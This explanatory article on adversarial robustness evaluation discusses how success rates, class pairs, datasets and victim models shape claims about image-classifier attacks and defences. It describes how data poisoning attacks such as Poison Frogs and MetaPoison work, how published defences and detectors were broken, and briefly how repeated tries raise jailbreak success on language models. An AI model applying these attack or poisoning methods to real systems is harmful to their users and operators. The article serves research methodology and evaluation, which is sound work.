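# How many datasets and class pairs an adversarial robustness study needs

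## What an attack success rate averages over

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately tampers with its inputs or training data. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a list. A change that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier choose the wrong class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count 2004 work on spam filters among the early cases of this problem. They write that in 2013 two groups independently discovered an effective way to compute the harmful change for a neural network.

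Researchers who devise an attack usually summarize its strength with one percentage, the attack success rate. This rate is an average over a chosen set of cases.

### Attacks and what counts as success

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Without limits the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limits are part of the threat model, which also states the attacker's goals and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call for a threat model in every study of a defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For images, the usual limit is a cap, written ε, on the size of the change, for instance on how much any pixel's value may differ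 from the original.

Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the victim model, the one the attacker wants to fool. This can work without querying the victim model beforehand. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants.

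A model f assigns the class f(x) to an image x, whose true class is y. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered image x′ gets any wrong class, so that f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t, where t is one chosen wrong class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that most papers report whichever result is stronger for their own case. Researchers proposing an attack run targeted attacks, because a targeted success is also an untargeted success, while those proposing a defence run untargeted attacks, because a model that withstands those also withstands targeted ones. The percentages in attack and defence papers may therefore describe different tasks.

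For N images, the untargeted attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For a targeted attack the condition becomes f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack:

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ]

### Images the model already got wrong

Researchers disagree about how to treat images that a classifier gets wrong before any attack. The formula in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by the whole dataset, so those images count as successes. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) divides only by the images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

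Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 800. The attack success rate is (200 + 400)/1,000, or 60%, over all images, and 400/800, or 50%, over the correctly classified images. Robust accuracy is 40% either way. An attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 20% over all images and 0% over the correctly classified ones.

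In general, let a be the model's accuracy before the attack and s the success rate over correctly classified images. If the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then

- robust accuracy = a(1 − s)
- success rate over all images = (1 − a) + as

If s is 50% for two models, one with an accuracy of 95% and the other with 80%, the whole-dataset count gives 52.5% for the more accurate model and 60% for the other, though the attack overturns the same share of correct answers in both. This matters most in tests of defences, which often reduce a model's accuracy on unaltered images. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) requires a correct answer on the original image for that reason, and *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, still states the rule explicitly. The distortion is smaller with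 targeted attacks, because an image the model already got wrong automatically counts as a success only if the wrong answer was t.

Papers also differ in which limits on the attacker they enforce when they count successes. Mahmood and Rathbun describe two black-box attacks on the same network, with reported success rates of 92.2% and 100%. The 92.2% includes only adversarial examples within a fixed distance of the original image, while the 100% was reported without that condition, so the two rates can't be used to tell which attack is better.

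### Images, models, datasets and seeds

Three datasets are common in this literature. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of animals and vehicles, 32 pixels square, also in ten classes. ImageNet is far larger, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that it has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes.

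Few studies attack all of ImageNet's validation images. Many use a fixed set of 1,000 images with preassigned target classes, which *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) traces to a 2017 competition. Others select their own images. For example, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) drew 100 at random from those that all five of its models classified correctly. This is sensible for studying transfer, but it probably biases the sample towards clear, typical pictures.

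The choice of victim model can change the success rate much more. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on thirteen victims, five of them defences. One standard attack, MI-FGSM, had an average success rate of 38.3%, with individual rates from 13.3% against a defence called DiffPure to 99.9% on ResNet-50 itself. The ResNet-50 rate doesn't measure transfer, and without it the average over the other twelve victims is 33.1%. The ranking of attacks also depends on the victims. PI-FGSM has a higher average than MI-FGSM (44.7% to 38.3%) but a lower rate on Swin, a transformer image classifier (20.6% to 28.1%).

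The effects of the dataset and the victim model are hard to separate, because a model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 can't be used on ImageNet. *On the Trade-Off* tested each attack on 78 CIFAR-10 models, of which 66 had some defence, and on 85 ImageNet models, of which 17 did. Comparing the average over all models for each dataset would therefore compare mostly defended models with mostly undefended ones.

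Many attacks also make random choices as they search, so their results can vary with the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. This variation can be slight. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports one attack repeated with three seeds on eleven victims. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points for any single victim and 0.3 for the average across victims. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but this variation is much smaller than the spread between Wang and colleagues' victims.

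The success rate also depends on the number of tries per case, which is easier to overlook. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate this effect for attacks that try to get a language model to give an answer it should refuse. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m tries is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of success. An image attack that starts from many random points and keeps the best result raises its success rate in a similar way, though its tries are seldom independent.

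### Class pairs

For targeted attacks there is one more thing to average over. A class pair is an ordered pair made up of the input's true class, the source, and the class the attacker wants, the target. Cat to dog and dog to cat are different pairs. With K classes, each source has K − 1 possible targets, so there are K(K − 1) pairs: 90 for MNIST or CIFAR-10, and 999,000 for ImageNet. (For a zero-shot classifier such as CLIP, which matches an image to whatever list of class descriptions it receives, K itself is up to the tester.)

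A full class-pair sweep, which runs the attack on every pair of classes, is feasible with ten classes. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) took 30,000 MNIST digits and tried to turn each one into each of the other nine digits. Overall, 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded, all on a single network, but the success rate varied from pair to pair. The same design on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take 49.95 million attempts.

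Researchers using ImageNet therefore sample class pairs, whether or not they describe it that way. The 1,000-image set, with one target per image, covers at most 1,000 of the 999,000 pairs, about one in a thousand, and most of those only once. In the 2016 transfer study, the researchers hand-picked each target to be far in meaning from the true class, so their targeted success rates are averages over distant pairs and don't measure success between similar classes.

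An average success rate can hide large differences between class pairs, as in this invented example. A researcher runs a targeted attack on a classifier with three classes, using 100 images for each of the six ordered pairs of source and target class. The table gives the success rates.

| Source | Target: cat | Target: dog | Target: truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 99% | 96% |
| Dog | 98% | – | 95% |
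| Truck | 4% | 94% | – |

The mean of the six rates is 81%, but the attack is very strong on five pairs and nearly useless on the sixth, truck to cat. From the mean alone, most readers would think it works more or less everywhere. A study of only the two easiest pairs, cat to dog and dog to cat, would report 98.5%, and testing ten thousand more cats and dogs would make that figure more precise but not closer to 81%. A researcher could get a similarly high figure without cherry-picking, because ten of the fifteen ways to choose two pairs from the six leave out truck to cat, and all ten give an average of at least 94.5%.

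Unequal numbers of attempts also change the overall success rate. With 500 attempts on cat to dog and 100 on each of the other five pairs, the same six rates give an overall rate of 88.2%.

How much the weak pair matters depends on the threat model. An attacker who only wants trucks misclassified can aim for dog and succeed at least 94% of the time, but one who needs trucks to pass as cats will succeed only 4% of the time. Carlini and colleagues point to malware detection as a field where only one pair may matter: malicious programs misclassified as harmless. The right number to report is then the rate for that pair, since an average over all pairs would obscure it.

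### Three questions inside "does it generalise?"

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug are alive after three years, that is a fact about those patients. Calling the drug better than the old one is a claim about patients outside the trial, so it needs a stated population. The paper is mainly about attacks on language models, but the same point applies to images. When somebody asks whether an attack result generalises, they could mean any of three populations.

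Someone who asks whether an attack success rate generalizes may be asking about more images of the same kind, with new cats and dogs from the same source but the same class pairs and victim model. Sampling more images answers this question, and an ordinary error bar on the success rate addresses it.

A claim about an attack's success rate may be meant to cover other classes of the same dataset. Testing cat to dog and dog to cat doesn't show how well the attack works on trucks, however many cat and dog images the test includes. Support for the broader claim depends on how many class pairs the researcher tested and how they were picked.

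A new dataset has different images and classes, usually a different number of classes, and often a different image size. It also requires a model trained for its classes. If the attack success rate changes, any of these differences could be the reason. Results from a single dataset can't show how much the rate varies between datasets.

Papernot and colleagues' MNIST study covers inputs and class pairs well, but only one dataset. It used 30,000 digits in three separate sets of 10,000, and the attack's success rates on them were 97.05%, 97.19% and 97.05%, so more digits of the same kind would hardly change the result. The study also tested all 90 class pairs in MNIST. However, its 270,000 attempts provide no evidence about whether the attack would do as well on photographs.

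## Why reviewers ask for more datasets and class pairs

Papernot and colleagues tested only digits. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether readers take their claim to be about digits or about images in general. Reviewers who ask for more datasets or class pairs may have the broader claim in mind, while the authors have the narrower one. The two sides then argue about the number of experiments without agreeing on which claim the experiments are meant to support.

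### Four kinds of claim

The most modest claim is that an attack can work at all. One success establishes it, as long as the model wouldn't have made the same mistake without the attack. *MetaPoison*, a 2020 paper on data poisoning, makes a claim of this kind. Its attack slightly changes a small share of the training images, whose labels stay correct, so that the trained network misclassifies one chosen test image. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), a large machine-learning conference, one reviewer credits the paper with the first attack of this type that works on networks trained from scratch, and puts its success rate against a Google service at around 20%. That rate is enough to show that such an attack is possible, so this claim doesn't need results on another dataset.

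Another common claim is that a particular defence fails. Whoever proposed the defence has normally specified the datasets and the limits on the attacker, so a critic needs to test it only on those datasets and within those limits.

A claim that one attack beats another needs broader evidence, because the ranking can depend on the victim model, as it did in Wang and colleagues' tests. The study must also run both attacks on the same cases, and adding datasets doesn't ensure that.

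The most ambitious claim is that an attack works in general, such as on any image classifier or for every class pair in a dataset. Requests for more datasets and class pairs are most relevant to this claim because it covers untested cases. The number of cases needed depends on how much the success rate varies among them.

Many papers combine the claim that an attack is possible with the claim that it is general. *MetaPoison* describes its attack as "general-purpose" in its subtitle, which is a much stronger claim than that the attack is possible. The phrase seems to refer to the range of attacker goals, though, rather than to datasets. A reviewer can accept that the attack is possible and still ask for evidence that it is general.

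### Refuting a defence and proposing one

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR. They tested each defence on a dataset for which its authors had claimed robustness, within the attacker limits those authors had set. If the authors had claimed robustness on both MNIST and another dataset, Athalye and colleagues used only the larger one.

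They ran untargeted attacks on the entire MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. On ImageNet, they drew 1,000 test images at random and gave each a random target class. They preferred targeted attacks there because an untargeted success can mean very little, such as when a German shepherd is classified as a Doberman.

Athalye and colleagues tested six of the defences on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST. They broke six of the nine completely and one partially. One dataset per defence was enough, because a claim of robustness on CIFAR-10 is false if the defence fails on CIFAR-10. They describe this as an asymmetry, since a critic has to find only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

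A critic can also choose the smaller dataset. In a post about breaking two later defences, Nicholas Carlini discusses only MNIST, because it is the simplest dataset and both papers make claims about it. Either choice leaves part of the defenders' claim untested, since a defence that fails on one dataset may work on another. But the claim as published is still wrong, and it seems fair to leave the defenders to argue for whatever remains of it.

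The critic does have to stay within the defenders' threat model. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size by one measure of distance. Someone who defeats it with changes that are small by a different measure has learned something useful about the defence, but hasn't broken it.

Testing each defence only where its developers claimed robustness can refute those claims, but it is a poor way to rank defences. Athalye and colleagues report a remaining accuracy of 55% for the MNIST defence and 47% for one of the CIFAR-10 defences. We can't conclude from this that the MNIST defence is stronger, because MNIST is a much easier task and the two tests measured the size of the attacker's changes differently. The researchers also conclude that the idea behind the MNIST defence gives 0% accuracy in principle, and that only practical imperfections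 kept their attack from achieving this.

People who propose a defence need far more evidence, though not necessarily from more datasets. Many attacks search for a harmful change by following the gradient, which indicates how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. Seven of the nine defences made this gradient useless, so the standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples existed. Running the same attacks on five more datasets would probably have produced misleading results there too. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the defenders had tried to run adaptive attacks, which are designed to target a particular defence. A reviewer of a new defence should therefore usually ask for a stronger attack before asking for another dataset.

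Carlini and colleagues point out that even mathematical proofs of robustness generally cover only a specific set of examples and guarantee nothing about other inputs.

### What the written guidance asks for

Carlini and colleagues' long checklist for evaluating defences has no item on the number of datasets or class pairs. The flaws they consider most severe mainly concern the threat model and the strength of the attacks. Two of their special-case items are more relevant.

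One recommendation is to use both targeted and untargeted attacks. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a particular wrong one, so either can succeed where the other fails. Trying every wrong class as a target sometimes works better than a single untargeted attack. In practice this is the same computation as a class-pair sweep, but its purpose is to find the worst outcome for each image, not to learn how success differs between pairs. A tester who has run it could report both the worst outcomes and the success rate for each pair with almost no extra work.

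The range of tests a defence needs depends on how broadly it is claimed to work. If a defence works only for images, the paper should say so. If the paper claims more, Carlini and colleagues recommend briefly examining one other domain, and suggest audio as the easiest comparison. They also recommend testing on rotated images and random noise if a defence is supposed to improve robustness generally, but not if it is aimed at one specific threat.

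"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" warns readers not to apply its checklist mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 failed some. Reviewers therefore can't cite the checklist as authority for a minimum number of datasets.

The NeurIPS (2026) paper checklist, which every submission must include, doesn't set a minimum either. Authors must make claims that match their results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. They should also discuss the scope of their claims, and the conference gives the example of an approach tested on only a few datasets or with a few runs. (The 2021 checklist had almost the same wording.) NeurIPS promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. An author with two datasets can therefore satisfy the checklist by claiming only what those datasets support.

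NeurIPS (2026) likewise asks in its reviewing guidelines whether experiments or theory support a paper's claims. It also has a category for highly original ideas whose scope is too large for one paper to validate. Authors who choose this category must still support their claims strongly, so they can't use it to justify a sweeping claim based on two convenient class pairs.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for major natural language processing conferences, gives the most explicit advice on requests for experiments. It tells reviewers that they can always think of another experiment, but a paper needs only enough evidence for its own claim. Reviewers should list further experiments as suggestions, not as reasons to reject. A reviewer who believes the claim is invalid without an extra comparison has to explain why.

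The same guidelines also cover the opposite fault. Reviewers should look out for benchmarks chosen without a clear reason, samples that don't represent the population in the claim, and authors who present the best results from an unknown number of trials. ACL Rolling Review accepts that every paper has a limited number of models and benchmarks, and that a reviewer might have picked different ones. Reviewers should judge whether the authors' selection suits their claim. This advice is about language research, but it would work just as well for attacks on images, and it is more useful than a fixed number of datasets.

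### What reviewers asked of two poisoning papers

The published reviews of two papers on data poisoning attacks, from 2018 and 2020, give some idea of how reviewers argue for more datasets and class pairs. These are only examples, and they are too old to show how reviewers argue today.

*Poison Frogs!* introduced an attack that adds correctly labelled but subtly altered images to the training data, again to get one chosen test image misclassified. The researchers tested it in transfer learning, where the victim reuses an existing network and retrains only its last layer, and in end-to-end training, where the victim trains every layer. The three NeurIPS 2018 reviewers had different complaints about breadth.

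One reviewer noted that the transfer-learning tests involved only two classes and asked how the attack would extend to more. Another considered the experiments insufficient and expected anyone who proposes a new attack to test it on large problems with many classes. Neither explicitly asked for a class-pair sweep, but both were in effect asking for evidence on more pairs, since more classes mean more pairs.

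The remaining reviewer wanted a better-matched experiment. The researchers had concluded that end-to-end training was harder to attack than transfer learning, but they had used different networks and different datasets for the two settings. The reviewer suggested running both on CIFAR. This seems the strongest of the three objections, because either difference could have produced the result, and adding a third dataset with a third network would only have made the cause harder to identify. After the researchers replied, the reviewer accepted that training the larger network from scratch might be infeasible, but still called the comparison too speculative.

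After reading the reply, the reviewer who had asked about more classes said the researchers could either tone down their claims about transfer learning or support them with more evidence. Many requests for more datasets or classes would be better in this form, because researchers can then decide whether the broader claim is worth the work.

With *MetaPoison*, the dispute was mostly about which attacks to test. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that each attack targeted a single test image, and asked about wider sets of targets and about indiscriminate attacks, which try to lower the model's overall accuracy. The researchers replied with results for indiscriminate attacks and argued that targeted attacks were the greater practical concern. The reviewer disagreed with that argument but found the new results very interesting, raised the score to 6, and recommended including them in the paper.

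The additional experiments don't seem to have changed the paper's main finding. The reviewer found the targeted results convincing but still considered their scope limited. The new results concerned a different question, and even the higher score may not have been due to them, since the reviewer attributed it to the method's potential.

Other reviewers of *MetaPoison* wanted a comparison with a second earlier attack, or tests beyond neural networks and image classification. One reviewer thought that readers of the abstract could mistake the attack for a much stronger one. That reviewer asked for a much easier change, a clearer statement that the attack works only for a single target known in advance.

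Both papers appeared at the conference, which is typical of papers with public reviews. Under its current rules, NeurIPS (2026) publishes the reviews of all accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree. Papers rejected because reviewers found the tests too narrow are therefore probably under-represented in the public reviews.

### How often such requests are unjustified

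Nobody seems to have counted how often reviewers of attack papers ask for more datasets or class pairs. The nearest evidence comes from natural language processing, where researchers call criticism "lazy thinking" when it rests on superficial rules of thumb instead of a thorough analysis of the paper. In *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to search the weaknesses listed in 684 reviews of 476 papers, and it extracted 1,776 passages that looked like lazy thinking. People with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of them. The most frequent kind of lazy thinking was a request for extra experiments without proper justification, ahead of complaints about novelty and language errors.

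This suggests that unjustified requests are common among lazy comments, but it doesn't show how common they are in reviews, because GPT-4 had already selected the passages. The category also includes requests for any kind of experiment, not just new datasets. Purkayastha and colleagues cite 24.3% from a report on the ACL 2023 conference, but that figure covers all lazy heuristics, as a share of the problems authors reported with their reviews.

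The labels are also somewhat uncertain. With the original guidelines, the two main annotators had an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They easily recognised passages with nothing wrong, but struggled to agree on which fault a bad passage had. Clearer guidelines and examples raised the score to 0.52.

One example from the paper closely resembles the complaint that an attack works "only on CIFAR-10". A reviewer objected that a study used only German data, which left doubts about other languages. ACL Rolling Review lists this as a lazy objection because studies of English alone have the same limitation and work on any single language is valuable. Those are good reasons to publish a study of German, but they don't show that its results hold for Finnish. If the study had claimed that its method worked across languages, the reviewer's doubt would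 have been reasonable.

### Favourable cases and the cost of more

Reviewers also ask for more datasets and class pairs because they can't see which cases the researchers tried and left out. Suppose an attack's true success rates are roughly normally distributed across class pairs, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If a researcher tries ten pairs chosen at random and reports only the best three, the reported success rate will average about 71%.

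Asking this researcher for three more pairs wouldn't solve the problem. If the paper adds the next three best results, the average of the six will still be about 62%. Three pairs drawn at random and reported whatever the outcome would give 50% on average, though a single such study could easily be off by 12 points. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to ask how the researcher chose the pairs before asking for more. Choosing targets at random, as Athalye and colleagues did on ImageNet, is a good answer.

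Researchers can make a biased selection without bad intentions. They may develop an attack on one pair, continue with the pairs where it works, and never think of the others as results. They may also copy the pairs from an earlier paper to allow a comparison. This is a sensible reason, but ACL Rolling Review reminds reviewers that precedent can be unsound.

However, testing more class pairs takes more computation, and the amount depends heavily on the attack. Testing all 90 of CIFAR-10's class pairs with 100 images each would take 9,000 attempts. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks with full access to the model generally converge in under 1,000 steps, so these attempts would take at most about 9 million steps. Attacks without such access, they note, may need over 100,000 queries each, or over 900 million in total. Each data poisoning attempt normally requires retraining a network,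 so even ten attempts per pair would require 900 training runs.

The labour in an extra experiment can be a bigger burden than the computing. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that tested the ICLR defences spent five times longer re-implementing them than evaluating their security. A request for a comparison on a new dataset may mean weeks of work on other people's methods. Making the request takes almost no effort, since most of the lazy passages that Purkayastha and colleagues collected were one sentence long.

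Conference rules limit what a late request for more experiments can achieve. NeurIPS lets authors report new results in their replies to reviewers, but they can't revise the paper during that period, and reviewers must base their recommendations on the original submission. The organisers want to spare authors a rush of new work. NeurIPS also considers it inappropriate to put critical experiments in an appendix if they support the main claims, so the nine pages of main text have to include at least the main results of any sweep on which a general claim depends.

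A good request considers both the reviewer's suspicion and the work needed to address it. Suppose a paper's abstract says an attack is effective on CIFAR-10, but the authors tested only three of the 90 class pairs. The reviewer could ask how the authors chose those three, and suggest that they either test a random sample of the others or name the three pairs in the abstract. Asking for more datasets would be a poor response, since the claim is only about CIFAR-10.

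## Choosing datasets and testing whether a result carries over

Researchers who claim that an attack or defence works beyond one dataset have to test it on another. The second dataset is useful only if it differs from the first in some way that could change the result. The table compares some common datasets on four properties that affect robustness. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, SVHN has colour photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-32 has the ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

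| Dataset | Numbers per image | Pixel values | Classes | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | Mostly black or white | 10 | About 6,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | Many greys | 10 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | Full colour | 10 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | Full colour | 100 | 500 |
| SVHN, with its extra images | 3,072 | Full colour | 10 | About 60,000 |
| ImageNet-32 | 3,072 | Full colour | 1,000 | About 1,280 |
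| ImageNet at 224 pixels square | 150,528 | Full colour | 1,000 | About 1,280 |

### MNIST and near-binary pixels

MNIST pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and few lie in between. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of them are close to 0 and 8% close to 1, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification can serve as a very simple defence.

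Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, and the defence rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. A pixel raised from 0.05 to 0.35 still rounds to 0, and one lowered from 0.9 to 0.6 still rounds to 1. Rounding removes every change to a pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the attacker can affect only about a tenth of an MNIST image.

Photographs have far more intermediate values. If their values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same attacker could push 60% of them across the threshold. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is much tighter, at 8/255 or about 0.03, but the attacker could still flip about 6% of the values, or roughly 190 of the 3,072 in each image. The defence would magnify each of these changes from 0.03 to 1. Rounding also removes shading that the classifier needs. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input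 Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) report that a network trained on fully rounded CIFAR-10 images classified 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.0% with the original images.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a simplified version of this contrast for two artificial tasks, each with two classes and d numbers per input. In one task, every number is either −1 or +1, like a black or white pixel. In the other, the numbers vary continuously around a class average. Without an attacker, a single training example is usually enough to bring the error down to 1% in either task.

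Now let an attacker change each number by up to ε. In the −1/+1 task one example is still enough, provided that ε is below 1 and the classifier rounds first. In the continuous task, no learning method can do much better than guessing with fewer than about

n = c ε²√d / log d

training examples, where c is a constant. Robustness therefore takes more data as inputs get larger, even though ordinary accuracy doesn't.

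Schmidt and colleagues also tried thresholding on real images. Replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer was alone enough to nearly match the best defences of the time against changes of up to 0.1. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference. They suspect that many successful MNIST defences work by learning to threshold. If so, a good result on MNIST alone may reflect the dataset more than the defence.

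Even on MNIST, rounding pixel values can make a classifier's robustness misleading. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes pairs of images that people read as different digits but become identical after rounding. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong.

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of pixel values more directly by altering whole datasets. They blurred MNIST digits to create greys, and pushed CIFAR-10's values towards 0 and 1, which they call saturation. They trained new networks on each version, with both ordinary training and adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from adversarial examples. The attacker's limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

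| Version of the dataset | Accuracy without attack, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturated (level 8) | 93.3% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Saturating CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 35 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two. This is consistent with the failure of thresholding as a defence on CIFAR-10, because the attacker now starts from saturated images, which are already nearly binary and have few values close to the threshold.

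Every version of a dataset has the same objects and labels, so differences in robustness between versions must come from the pixel values. Even making CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker changed robust accuracy considerably, while ordinary accuracy barely changed. Two sets of photographs of the same objects could therefore give different robust accuracy just because the photographers used different exposures.

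### Image size, classes and training images

Larger images can be easier to attack because the attacker can change every pixel slightly. Ding and colleagues give an artificial example in which each pixel has a random value between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether the average is above one half. An attacker who raises or lowers every pixel by ε shifts the average by ε, however many pixels there are. But the average tends to be closer to one half in larger images, because its standard deviation is √(1/(12d)) for an image with d values. If ε is 0.01, the attacker could change the class of about 67% of images with 784 values and 95% of images with 3,072. In real photographs neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the effect is probably much weaker.

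There is some evidence from real images too that larger images are easier to attack. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained the same type of network on several datasets without any defence, then attacked each network with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. One dataset consisted of celebrity photographs at three sizes, sorted into four classes by hair colour. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 28% of the images at 32 pixels square, 70% at 64 and 98% at 128. The photographs and classes were the same at each size, so this is close to a controlled test of image size.

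With the usual limit of 8/255, all three success rates were 100%. A researcher who used only that limit would have concluded that image size made no difference.

The number of classes probably matters as well. On 32×32-pixel images with a perturbation limit of 1/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 28% of the celebrity photographs (four classes), 56% of CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 74% of CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 99.7% of ImageNet-32 (1,000 classes). Some of these successes may be images the networks already got wrong, but leaving those out wouldn't change the order. A bigger problem is that the datasets also differ in their pictures and the number of training images per class.

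We expect an untargeted attack to benefit from more classes, because it has more wrong answers to choose from and some of them are likely to be close to the right one. ImageNet, for example, has 147 categories of dogs (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024, *ImageNot*). A targeted attack has to reach one particular class, so adding others doesn't give it more ways to succeed.

The distance between classes is not enough to explain all these differences or to predict how robust a network will be. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy tended to rise with the distance between classes in their altered datasets. They then reduced the contrast of original and rounded MNIST until the classes were exactly as close as in one of the blurred versions. Robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% for the blurred images, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the rounded ones.

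The number of training images mainly affects defences that rely on training. Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and got a robust accuracy of 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy was around 90%. Ding and colleagues found that robust accuracy on MNIST stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, whereas on CIFAR-10 it was still rising when they used the whole training set. A defence might therefore do badly on a new dataset because it had too few training examples, rather than because of the images themselves.

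### Results that changed with the dataset

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of attacks across datasets. The researchers split well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 untargeted white-box attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, two network traffic datasets, one of phishing websites and one of malware.

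For each size of change, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved. They then ranked the attacks by how close each came to that lowest accuracy across all sizes. No attack was best throughout. To see whether the rankings carried over, they calculated the rank correlation between the rankings for each pair of datasets, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

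When the size of a change was measured by the largest alteration to any one value, the MNIST ranking carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST. The ranking on one network-traffic dataset likewise carried over to the other. But the CIFAR-10 ranking didn't carry over to any other dataset, however the change was measured.

Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the size of CIFAR-10's images, which have almost four times as many values as MNIST's. That is plausible, but CIFAR-10 was also the only dataset of colour photographs, so either difference could explain the result. Shrinking CIFAR-10's images to 16 pixels square would help separate the two explanations, because each image would then have 768 values, nearly as many as an MNIST image.

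Changing the victim model could alter the ranking of attacks just as much. On MNIST, with one measure of change to the image, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. Adding a defended model on the same dataset may be a tougher test of an attack ranking than adding a similar dataset.

Tests of detectors also show large differences between datasets. A detector tries to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two were effective only on simple datasets.

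Three of the ten detectors used networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. On MNIST, two of them caught 98.5% and 98% of the examples from an attacker who didn't know about the detectors. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant also flagging 40% of ordinary images. The researchers who proposed these two detectors had made no claims about CIFAR-10, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows that success on MNIST is weak evidence of success on photographs.

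Both detectors also failed on MNIST once the attacker took them into account. The attack succeeded every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. This better attack on the first dataset exposed a more serious weakness than testing on a second dataset would have.

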